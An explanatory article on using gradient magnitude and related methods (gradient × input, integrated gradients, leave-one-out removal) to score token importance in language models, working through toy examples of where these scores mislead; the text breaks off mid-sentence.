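# Gradient magnitude as a measure of token importance in language models, and where it misleads

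## What does the gradient of a token measure?

Gradient magnitude measures how strongly a language model's output responds to a very small change in one token, or piece, of its input. Finding it for every token in a text at once takes little computation, and researchers have used it for more than a decade as a measure of importance, on the assumption that words with larger gradients matter more to the output. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on explaining language models, describes a token as important if changing it would change the output a lot, and treats a high gradient as the sign of that. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the list of numbers that represents a token, while changing or removing a word is a large change. The main difficulty is knowing when the effect of the tiny change is a fair guide to the effect of the large one.

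### From text to gradient

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. For each token, the model looks up a token embedding, which is a vector (a list of d numbers) learned in training.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows in a decoder-only model, the design of the GPT family, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention blocks carry information from earlier positions to later ones, feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position, and each block adds its result to the vector already there. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one raw score for each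 vocabulary entry. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_w = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Training adds one more step, computing the loss, which is usually −log p_w, where w is the token that actually came next. The loss is small when the model gave w a high probability.

The forward pass computes logits from embeddings. Because every step is differentiable, a backward pass can use the chain rule to compute the derivative of one output number with respect to the embeddings, multiplying derivatives layer by layer. Training uses the same backward pass to get derivatives for the model's weights, which it then adjusts. Computing importance scores requires only the derivatives for the embeddings and leaves the weights unchanged.

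The backward pass starts from an output number called the target score, s, which can be a logit, a probability, a log-probability or a loss. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) says to start from the prediction rather than from the loss used in training, but practice varies.

One forward and one backward pass over a prompt of n tokens yield n vectors of d numbers each. The vector for token i is its input gradient, gᵢ = ∂s/∂eᵢ, where eᵢ is the token's embedding. Each component of gᵢ is the rate at which s changes as the matching component of eᵢ increases, with the rest of the input held fixed.

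### Five quantities

A token's gradient is a vector with hundreds or thousands of components, and researchers have several ways of reducing it to a score. They call nearly all the results "importance", "saliency" or "attribution", which causes a large part of the confusion.

The gradient norm is the length of the input gradient. The usual version is the L2 norm,

‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … + gᵢ_d²),

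and some authors use the L1 norm, the sum of the components' absolute values. Either way the number is never negative and carries no information about the gradient's direction.

Gradient × input is the dot product of the input gradient and the token's own embedding:

gᵢ · eᵢ = gᵢ₁eᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂eᵢ₂ + … + gᵢ_d eᵢ_d

It has a sign, so it can separate tokens that push the target score up from tokens that push it down.

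The one-hot gradient is the derivative with respect to the vector that selects a token's embedding. This vector has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying the embedding matrix by it gives the token's embedding. The one-hot gradient has one entry for every vocabulary item v, equal to gᵢ · E_v, where E_v is the embedding of v. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived this for text, and their formula shows that the entry for the token present is gradient × input. People who search for replacement tokens use the other entries because these concern tokens that are not in the text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, represent the input as a table of tokens by vocabulary items, so "the gradient" in their work means the one-hot gradient,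 and a length computed over its entries is not the gradient norm defined above.

Integrated gradients come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information; for text they suggest embeddings of all zeros. It moves the whole input x in a straight line from the baseline b to its real value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

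IGᵢ = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂eᵢ at the point b + α(x − b) dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The token scores add up to s(x) − s(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

The removal effect is the plainest of the five: take the token out, run the model again, and subtract.

Rᵢ = s(x) − s(x without token i)

Removing one token at a time is called leave-one-out. It requires a forward pass for every token, and it is the only one of these methods that measures the effect of actually changing the text.

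### A two-token model by hand

Take a model so simple that every quantity can be worked out on paper. It reads two tokens, A and B, each with an embedding of two numbers, and its target score is a weighted sum:

s = 3·a₁ + 4·a₂ + 0·b₁ + 2·b₂

Let A have the embedding (3, −2) and B the embedding (1, 3). Then A adds 9 − 8 = 1 to the score and B adds 0 + 6 = 6, so s = 7. Since the model is linear, the gradients are the weights, (3, 4) for A and (0, 2) for B, whatever the embeddings are. Removing a token here means setting its embedding to zero.

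| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, −2) | (1, 3) |
| Input gradient | (3, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient norm, L1 | 7 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 6 |
| Score after removal | 6 | 1 |
| Removal effect | 1 | 6 |

A is far more important than B by gradient norm, but removing B has six times the effect of removing A. Gradient × input matches the removal effect exactly, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline would too, because the gradient is the same everywhere along the path. The model has no curvature and no interaction between the tokens, so the gradient norm disagrees with the removal effect only because it leaves out the tokens' embeddings. A's embedding is nearly at right angles to A's gradient.

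### The first-order estimate

The link between a gradient and a real edit is the Taylor expansion. If the embedding e of one token moves by a small step δ, the target score becomes

s(e + δ) = s(e) + g · δ + a remainder,

and the remainder shrinks faster than δ as the step gets smaller. Now let the step be the whole way from e to some other vector b, so that δ = b − e, and drop the remainder:

s(b) − s(e) ≈ g · (b − e)

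This is the first-order estimate of the change when b replaces e. With b = 0, the estimated change is −g · e, a fall of g · e, so gradient × input estimates the effect of removing a token when removal means zeroing its embedding. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes gradient × input as treating the whole network as if it were linear. The error in this estimate is the remainder, which may be large because the step from one embedding to another is not small.

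An exact formula is available for comparison. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the effect of zeroing one input equals that input multiplied by its average gradient, where the average runs over all the values between zero and the real one while the other inputs stay put. The same holds for a whole embedding, with a dot product in place of the multiplication. So gradient × input, the removal effect and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all have the form "embedding times gradient", and they differ in where they take the gradient:

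- gradient × input takes it at the real input only;
- the removal effect averages it while this one embedding grows from zero to its real value;
- integrated gradients average it while all the embeddings grow together.

In a linear model, the gradient is the same at all these places. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare correctly predict the effect of removing any set of inputs if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. One of their networks, a very shallow classifier of film reviews, came close to behaving linearly. Each word contributed to the output more or less independently of context, and the methods gave equivalent results.

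The gradient norm enters this picture through the geometry of the dot product. If θ is the angle between the gradient and the step, then

|g · (b − e)| = ‖g‖ ‖b − e‖ |cos θ| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖b − e‖.

The norm therefore gives an upper limit on the size of the first-order estimate. (For the L1 norm, the limit is ‖g‖₁ times the largest single component of the step.) In the two-token model, the limit for removing A is 5 × 3.61, about 18, which is far above the real effect of 1. For B it is 2 × 3.16, about 6.3, which is close to the real effect of 6.

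A small norm guarantees a small estimate for every replacement within a given distance, but a large norm only makes a large estimate possible. To reach the limit, the step would have to point directly along or against the gradient, and the vocabulary may contain no token in either direction. The true change can exceed the limit, because the limit doesn't apply to the remainder.

### Sensitivity and contribution

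One can ask how sensitive a model's output is to an input or how much the input contributed to the output, and the two questions can have different correct answers. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the final capital is more sensitive to the second investment, and an extra dollar would earn more there. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

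*Towards better understanding* calls these local and global attribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the same distinction and adds that a local score must be multiplied by the input to estimate a change in the output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that the two also differ in units, since a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input and a contribution is in units of output. Its example is Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) with both inputs at zero. The derivatives are 1 and 0, which favours X₁, but the output of 1 comes entirely from the cosine term.

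The gradient norm depends on units, which for token embeddings means the scale on which the model stores them. Suppose we multiply token A's embedding by ten and divide its weights by ten. The model's score for this text and the effect of removing A stay the same, and gradient × input is still 1. But A's gradient norm drops from 5 to 0.5, which puts it below B's.

Real classifiers show similar disagreements. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues applied several methods to one sentence, using a BERT language model they had trained to classify film reviews. The L2 gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer checking whether the model associated that name with positive or negative reviews could have found support for either answer.

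Ancona and colleagues point out that sensitivity is the right thing to measure for adversarial perturbations, where the aim is to find the smallest change to an input that disrupts the output. It is the wrong measure only when the aim is to find out what a token contributed.

### From pixels to prompts

The use of gradient size to measure importance in deep networks spread to text from work on images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of a class such as "dog". They began with a linear classifier, where they took the magnitude of a pixel's weight to define its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. They therefore took the absolute value of the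 derivative at each pixel, or the largest of the three channel values for colour images. They called the result a saliency map and could compute it with one backward pass.

As evidence, they used the maps to outline objects and entered the boxes around them in a 2013 localisation contest, without having trained on any object positions. The maps located the objects roughly, with an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The premise about linear models does less harm with pixels than with words, because a pixel is a single number on a scale shared by all pixels, whereas an embedding has a direction. The two-token model shows the harm that ignoring this direction can do. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reported the obvious alternative, covering parts of an image and measuring how the classifier's output changed.

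Denil and colleagues applied the gradient method to text a year later, to find the most informative sentences in film reviews. They computed the loss as if the opposite of the network's predicted label were correct, then took the derivative of that loss. A separate simple classifier given only the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences could tell positive from negative reviews 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on a random fifth of the sentences. The chosen sentences clearly carried the sentiment, but this does not quite show that the network itself relied on them.

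For text, later authors usually cite Li, Chen and colleagues (2015). *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* computed the absolute value of the derivative for every dimension of every word embedding in three recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. As one would hope, for "I hate the movie" all three networks showed high values at "hate" and low values elsewhere.

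The result was different for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest network, nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause and almost none on "I hate the movie". Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and when Li and colleagues gave it the second clause alone, it classified that as positive with high confidence. The first clause was therefore deciding the result despite its tiny gradients. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are perhaps only a rough approximation to individual contributions and may not cope with highly nonlinear cases. This early warning concerned important words with small gradients, the reverse of the error in the two-token model.

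Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the L1 gradient norm, gradient × input and removal to two decoder-only models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the same two gradient formulas for Transformer language models, and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses both the L1 and L2 forms of the norm. The formulas had hardly changed since the work on photographs, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, compared with a sentiment classifier's few labels.

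### Choices that change the answer

A token's gradient depends on the target score, so that score has to be chosen first. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Yin and Neubig found that gradient × input on the score of "barking" usually gives the most weight to the token just before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable, since "from" requires a verb in "-ing", but it does not explain why the verb was "barking". So they took the gradient of the difference between the predicted token's score and a rival's. With the model, text and prediction unchanged, "dog" stood out when the rival was "crying", and "stop" stood out when it was "walking".

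The contrastive norm is the length of the difference between the two gradients, which is not the same as the difference between their lengths. Yin and Neubig checked the contrastive scores on sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar, as "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". The contrastive scores agreed with the grammar better overall, while the ordinary ones did not always beat random numbers. This test measures agreement with what a linguist expects the model to use, which is weaker than faithfulness, the match between a score and what the model actually uses.

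The choice between logit, probability and loss matters in some places and not in others, and a little calculus shows where. The gradient of p_w is the gradient of log p_w multiplied by p_w, and the gradient of the loss is the gradient of log p_w with its sign reversed. Within a single text, then, the norm ranks the tokens identically for all three. The logit is different, because

∇ log p_w = ∇z_w − Σ_v p_v ∇z_v.

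A token can have a large gradient for the log-probability merely because it changes the logits of competing outputs. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this problem when generating typical images of a class by using raw class scores, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Bastings and colleagues found that choosing logits or probabilities made no difference for the gradient norm, but their classifiers had only two classes. In that case, switching from logits to probabilities multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of tokens should not change.

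How the vector is reduced to one number matters less, as long as it isn't done by averaging the components. Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on data with planted tokens that determined the label, and counted how many of the top-ranked tokens were the planted ones. On BERT, the L1 and L2 norms did equally well, with precision between 0.87 and 1.00 across nine combinations of dataset and planted pattern. The mean of the components, which other researchers had used, had precision between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative components cancel.

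The baseline can matter just as much. In the two-token model, zeroing A lowers the score by 1, but replacing A with a token whose embedding is (0, 2) raises it by 7. In the same experiments, integrated gradients on BERT found a single planted token in short reviews with a precision of 0.29 using a zero baseline and 0.71 using the embedding of BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. On longer reviews, the precisions were 0.59 and 0.99. Gradient × input has the zero baseline built in, so its baseline can't be changed.

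Last, "removal" can mean several operations. Yin and Neubig set the embedding to zero, which leaves a vector that corresponds to no word. Ferrando and colleagues describe deleting the token. Deletion shortens the text and changes the position of every later token, so it is not a step in embedding space, and the first-order estimate does not strictly apply. Replacing the token with another real word keeps the text natural but introduces that word's meaning.

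Masking replaces a token with a placeholder, which the model may not handle properly. Madsen and colleagues note that masked language models usually train with only 12% or 15% of their tokens masked, and that later fine-tuning is likely to erase what they learned about the mask token. A drop in the score may therefore reflect unfamiliar input rather than the missing word. Bastings and colleagues saw signs of this in LIME, a method that hides random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the results. The vocabulary's "unknown word" token worked better than the mask token in almost all configurations, and erasing tokens was on average worse than masking them. To address the problem, Madsen and colleagues fine-tune the model with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked in half of each training batch, so that masked text is no longer unusual input.

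## Why can a token have a large gradient when removing it changes nothing?

Removing a token with a large gradient may change little because it moves the token's embedding in a direction that barely affects the model's output, or because the output changes steeply at first but soon levels off or reverses. A high score for such a token is a false alarm. The opposite error, a low score for a token whose removal changes a lot, is a miss.

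At least six mechanisms cause these errors, and all of them occur in models small enough to work out by hand. Several also make gradient × input misleading, and redundancy makes the removal test itself misleading.

### Direction

Suppose a model reads two tokens, u and v, and computes

f = 3u₁ + 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂.

Let u = (0, 2) and v = (2, 2), so that f = 2. The input gradient is (3, 0) for u and (0.5, 0.5) for v, with norms of 3 and 0.71. The gradient norm therefore ranks u above v, but setting u to zero leaves the score at 2, while setting v to zero lowers it to 0. The norm is large for u because the model is very sensitive to its first component, even though that component is already 0. Gradient × input gives 0 for u and 2 for v, which matches how much the score drops when each is set to zero.

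When embeddings have many dimensions, the gradient norm can greatly overstate the first-order estimate of a token's effect. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.036 for d = 768. Embeddings and gradients are not random, because training shapes both, but the first-order estimate can easily be only a few percent of the limit that the gradient norm sets.

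The gradient norm of 3 still correctly measures sensitivity, because replacing u with a token whose embedding is (1, 2) would raise the score by 3.

Gradient × input corrects this error only if zero is a sensible way to represent a missing token. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that computed the same function of handwritten digits, one with pixel values stored from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The plain gradients were identical, but gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline differed between the networks. The same happens to u if the model stores its embedding as (1, 2) and computes 3(u₁ − 1) instead of 3u₁. The outputs don't change, but gradient × input for u rises from 0 to 3, and so does the effect of zeroing it. Swapping u for another real word has the same effect under either way of storing it.

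### Curvature

Now let the token be a single number x, with f(x) = x(1 − x) and x = 1. The slope is 1 − 2x = −1, so the gradient norm is 1. Gradient × input is −1, which predicts that removing the token by setting x to 0 will raise the score by 1. But f(0) = f(1) = 0, so removal changes nothing. As x moves from 1 to 0, the score rises to 0.25 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0.

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding can't help here, because the error comes from the higher-order terms that the first-order estimate omits. The second-order term is ½ · (−2) · 1² = −1, which exactly cancels the predicted rise. Curvature can also cause the opposite error, where the gradient is zero but removing the token changes the output. For example, (1 − x)² is flat at x = 1 but rises to 1 at x = 0.

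Attention has this kind of curvature. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and multiplies it by a key vector from every position it can read. The products determine how much the head takes from each position's value vector, which holds the content. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-number example in which the same input feeds both the query and the key. With an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero therefore removes 180. But the gradient is 4·15 + 12·5 = 120, and multiplying it by the input of 3 gives 360, twice the true effect. The gradient adds the input's effect through the query with the key held fixed to its effect through the key with the query held fixed, although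 changing the input changes both.

### Saturation

Saturation nearly always causes misses, in which an important token has a small gradient. Suppose a token adds 12 to a logit, raising it from −2 to 10, and the model turns this logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At z = 10, the probability is 0.99995 and the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.00005. The first-order estimate of the token's effect is 12 times this slope, or about 0.0005, but removing the token lowers the probability to 0.12.

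*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses a simpler case, F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Using the gradient as the importance score therefore violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, the requirement that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score.

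A sigmoid at the end of the model preserves the ranking of tokens within one text, but it makes comparisons between texts misleading because a confident prediction will appear to depend on nothing. Saturation inside the network that affects only one token's path also distorts the ranking within a text. If we add a second token, y = 1, to the ReLU example through a term 0.1y, then y has a gradient of 0.1 and x has a gradient of 0, although removing x changes the score ten times as much as removing y.

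For the sigmoid, we can avoid the flattening by taking the gradient of the logit instead. Gradient × input is then 12, exactly the token's contribution to the logit, but using logits has a different problem.

### The target score

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function g of the input to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential in the softmax formula gains the same factor exp(g), which cancels. The loss and its gradients also stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

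For instance, suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no" with logits 2a and 0, and ignores another token, c. With a = c = 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.88. Adding 50c to both logits makes them 52 and 50, which keeps the probability at 0.88. But the gradient of the "yes" logit is now 50 with respect to c and 2 with respect to a. Removing c lowers both logits by 50, so the prediction doesn't change.

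Removing the token also changes the logit by 50, so a test that compares gradients with changes in logits would show perfect agreement and miss the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that such tests always measure the change in probabilities or accuracy.

Since the loss doesn't depend on g, training on the loss alone doesn't determine g. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why logit gradients in ordinary image classifiers look as sensible as they do. Their hypothesis relies on reading a logit as the logarithm of a probability density, which describes what typical images of a class look like. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, to bring this implicit density closer to the real data, and the gradient maps improved. Moving it further away made the maps worse. If they are right, part of a logit gradient reflects how typical an input is for the class rather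 than what decided between the classes.

A shared shift can also be deliberate. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered so that its logit-based heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner for every class. The alteration left its probability-based heatmaps unchanged.

Contrasting two candidate outputs removes the shift, because g cancels in the difference. In the example, the gradient of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is 2 for a and 0 for c. The difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so a contrastive gradient is the same whether it uses logits or log-probabilities.

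Yin and Neubig used contrasts for a different reason, to remove the evidence shared by two candidate words. In their grammar tests, contrasts tended to help more when the word that determined which candidate was grammatical was further from the prediction.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Across 4,000 answers, the students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When the explanation showed the effects of removing tokens instead, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are small, and they measure how useful an explanation is to a reader rather than how faithful it is to the model.

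Each contrast covers only one rival out of tens of thousands, but a few contrasts may be enough. Yin and Neubig grouped rivals by which input tokens distinguished them from the predicted word, and found that linguistically similar rivals ended up in the same group. When the predicted word was a male pronoun, for example, one group contained female pronouns. Contrasting the predicted word with one rival from each group may therefore cover most of the distinctions that matter.

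*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using probabilities, which is another remedy for the shift. The remedy is incomplete because, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, loss gradients can also differ widely when the losses are almost the same. A term such as 0.001·sin(10,000x) never changes the output by more than 0.001, but its slope reaches 10.

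### Normalisation

Transformers repeatedly rescale the vectors that pass through them. Ferrando and colleagues describe the standard operation, layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Newer models such as Llama 2 use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean.

A stripped-down version shows what this does to gradients:

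f(e) = u · e / ‖e‖

The output depends on the direction of e but not on its length. With u = (5, 0) and e = (3, 4), the output is 3, the gradient is (0.64, −0.48) and the gradient norm is 0.8. Doubling e to (6, 8) leaves the output at 3 and halves the gradient norm to 0.4. If two token embeddings point the same way, the shorter one gets the larger gradient norm, although both give the same output.

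Gradient × input does worse, because it misses the token completely. For e = (3, 4) it is 0.64·3 − 0.48·4 = 0, and it is zero for every other e too, because it measures the rate at which the score changes as the embedding gets longer, and here length has no effect. Yet removing the token takes the output from 3 to 0, given the usual small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

This zero and the doubling in the attention example both follow from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If scaling an embedding by a factor t multiplies the output by tᵏ, then gradient × input equals k times the output. A linear model has k = 1, so gradient × input is correct. A query-key product has k = 2, which produces the doubling, and a normalised output has k = 0, which produces the zero.

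In a real transformer the cancellation is only partial, because of residual connections. Modern models normalise the input to each block but add the block's output to the original, unnormalised vector. Suppose the embedding is (1, 0) and the first block adds (0, 1). The sum is (1, 1), which the next normaliser turns into (0.71, 0.71). If we double the embedding, the first block receives the same normalised input and again adds (0, 1), but the sum is now (2, 1), which normalises to (0.89, 0.45). The embedding's length therefore matters, because it sets the balance between the original word and whatever the blocks have added. Gradient × input is no longer zero, but it measures how fast this balance shifts, which may have little to do with the effect of removing the word.

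Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out how much of the total score gets lost. They start from completeness, which they call conservation, with the model's whole output as the total to be shared out. When gradient × input passes backwards through a layer normalisation, they prove, the total shrinks by the factor

ε / (ε + Var),

where Var is the variance of the incoming numbers and ε is the small constant in the denominator. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through. Only the residual connections carry the rest around the normaliser.

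Attention breaks conservation too. Under a simplifying assumption about averages, the error equals twice the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors, weighted by the gradient at the head's output. A head computes its scores from those same vectors, so the covariance is unlikely to be zero. The explanation will therefore give some heads too much weight and others too little. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the gradient × input scores with the model's output for a sentiment classifier and a handwritten-digit classifier. For the digit classifier, the sum and the output were almost anticorrelated.

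### Attention that readjusts

The attention weights at each position must add up to one, so when one weight falls, the others rise. Edin and colleagues call the result attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If the first position's attention score is suppressed, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Suppressing both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

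The gradient behaves in the same way. Write aⱼ for the attention score of position j before the softmax, sⱼ for its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ for the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight. Then

∂s/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ),

where s without an index is the target score as before. If the positions that share the attention contribute equally, each difference gⱼ − gₖ is zero or has a negligible weight in front of it, and the gradient vanishes. A head can thus rely on two positions while the gradients of both attention scores are close to zero.

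Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most influential 1% of attention weights in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They found it in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times, depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts also depend on the thresholds they chose. Suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of their separate effects, which is stronger evidence than the counts.

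For whole tokens, the same readjustment can make the gradient overstate the effect of deletion, because a token acts through its value as well as its attention score. In the example, each value enters the output with weight 0.5, so the gradient with respect to each value is 0.5, and multiplying by the value of 1 gives a score of 0.5. Yet deleting either token leaves the output at 1. This doesn't clearly mean the gradient is wrong. It correctly predicts the effect of zeroing a token's value while leaving its attention in place, and the two scores add up to 1, which is the effect of deleting both tokens.

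Layer normalisation readjusts in a similar way. If one component contributes less to a vector, the normaliser divides the vector by a smaller number, which amplifies the other contributions.

### Redundancy

A model may have more than one sufficient reason for its output, as when a review contains both "excellent" and "superb". A simple function with this property is

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

which equals 1 if either a or b is 1. At a = b = 1, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, and the derivative with respect to b is 0 as well. Removing a alone leaves f at 1, and so does removing b alone. Removing both takes it to 0.

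Gradients and leave-one-out agree here, but both are wrong about the pair. Edin and colleagues compare the situation to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have been fatal. Preventing only one soldier at a time from shooting would not save the prisoner, so neither soldier appears responsible.

Leave-one-out can also overstate importance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the product of 2, 3 and 4. Setting any factor to zero reduces the output from 24 to zero, so the three removal effects add up to 72.

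Single removal is therefore an imperfect standard for judging gradients. It correctly measures the effect of removing one token while keeping the others, but people don't always mean this by importance. A token with a large gradient and no removal effect may be irrelevant, or another token may make up for its absence. Removing the token together with its suspected substitutes can distinguish these cases, provided one knows which tokens to suspect. A prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and too many larger groups to test them all.

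### What integrated gradients repair

Integrated gradients can capture a change that has levelled off at the real input. The table shows their values for the examples above, with a zero baseline.

| Example | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, token u | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature, x(1 − x) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturation, sigmoid | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
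| Shifted logit, token c | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 on the logit, 0 on the probability |
| Normalisation, e = (3, 4) | 0.8 | 0 | about 0 with 50 points | 3 |
| Redundancy, token a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 alone, 1 together with b |

Integrating the gradient along the path accounts correctly for direction, curvature and saturation. In the sigmoid example, 98% of the change in output happens in the first half of the path, where the logit rises from −2 to 4, so the slope at the end contributes little to the total.

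With many tokens, the flat stretch is less harmless. The tokens' contributions cancel out where the output is flat along the path, but one token can still have a large positive contribution there and another a large negative one, and both go into the final scores. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines whether the steep stretch dominates the sum and how the gradients from the flat stretch affect the scores.

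The shifted logit is a problem because the quantity being explained is a single logit. Fixing it requires explaining a difference between logits or a probability instead. Averaging gradients along a path does not help, because it still explains the same logit.

The failure on the normalised example comes from the zero baseline. Moving from zero to e changes only the vector's length, which the normaliser removes, so the slope along the path is zero except in a tiny interval next to the baseline. A sum over 50 evenly spaced points misses nearly all of that interval. In a transformer, a path from zero lengthens all the embeddings together, and the first normaliser will undo most of that change. This may partly explain why the mask token was a much better baseline than zero in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

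Integrated gradients give two redundant tokens, a and b, scores of 0.5 each, which at least suggests that both are involved. But they also give 0.5 each for f = a·b, where removing either token reduces the output to zero. The scores alone therefore can't show whether a token is indispensable or has a substitute.

### What modified backward rules repair

Another approach changes only the backward pass. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the divisor in each layer normalisation as constants when computing the gradient, then multiply gradient × input as usual. In the normalised example, fixing the divisor at 5 makes the gradient (1, 0), and its dot product with e = (3, 4) is 3, the correct removal effect.

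They tested the rules by starting from a text of "unknown word" tokens, restoring the real tokens in order of their scores, and recording how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a random order scored 0.664 and ordinary gradient × input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised the score to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone raised it to 0.907, and the two together raised it to 0.908, so normalisation was evidently the larger problem on this dataset.

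A token can influence the output by changing which tokens a head attends to, even if the head copies none of that token's content. Treating attention weights as constants gives such a token no credit from that head.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) does send credit back through the attention weights. Like the rules of Ali et al., it belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide the output score among the inputs layer by layer while keeping the total constant. When two quantities are multiplied, AttnLRP gives each half the credit. You et al. show that the result then depends on how the code groups the multiplications. For example, the factors in 2·3·4 receive credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2·3)·4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2·(3·4).

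This violates implementation invariance, which *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) defines as requiring that two networks computing the same function always get identical attributions. You et al. also built two small attention networks, without softmax, that differed only in the order of multiplication. The two networks' AttnLRP scores correlated at 0.79, whereas their integrated gradients and removal effects were identical. But passing this test doesn't guarantee agreement with removal, since the integrated gradients correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out.

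You and colleagues suspected that the softmax was a second source of error, because a linear approximation at the current attention scores gives little information about what happens when a score is removed. On BERT, they compared AttnLRP with the rules of Ali and colleagues, which skip the softmax. Skipping it raised the average correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 on short film reviews, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on longer ones. They measured removal effects on the logit, so a shift shared by all the logits could have influenced both sides of the comparison.

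Edin and colleagues keep the path through the softmax and try to estimate the effect of several attention scores changing together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

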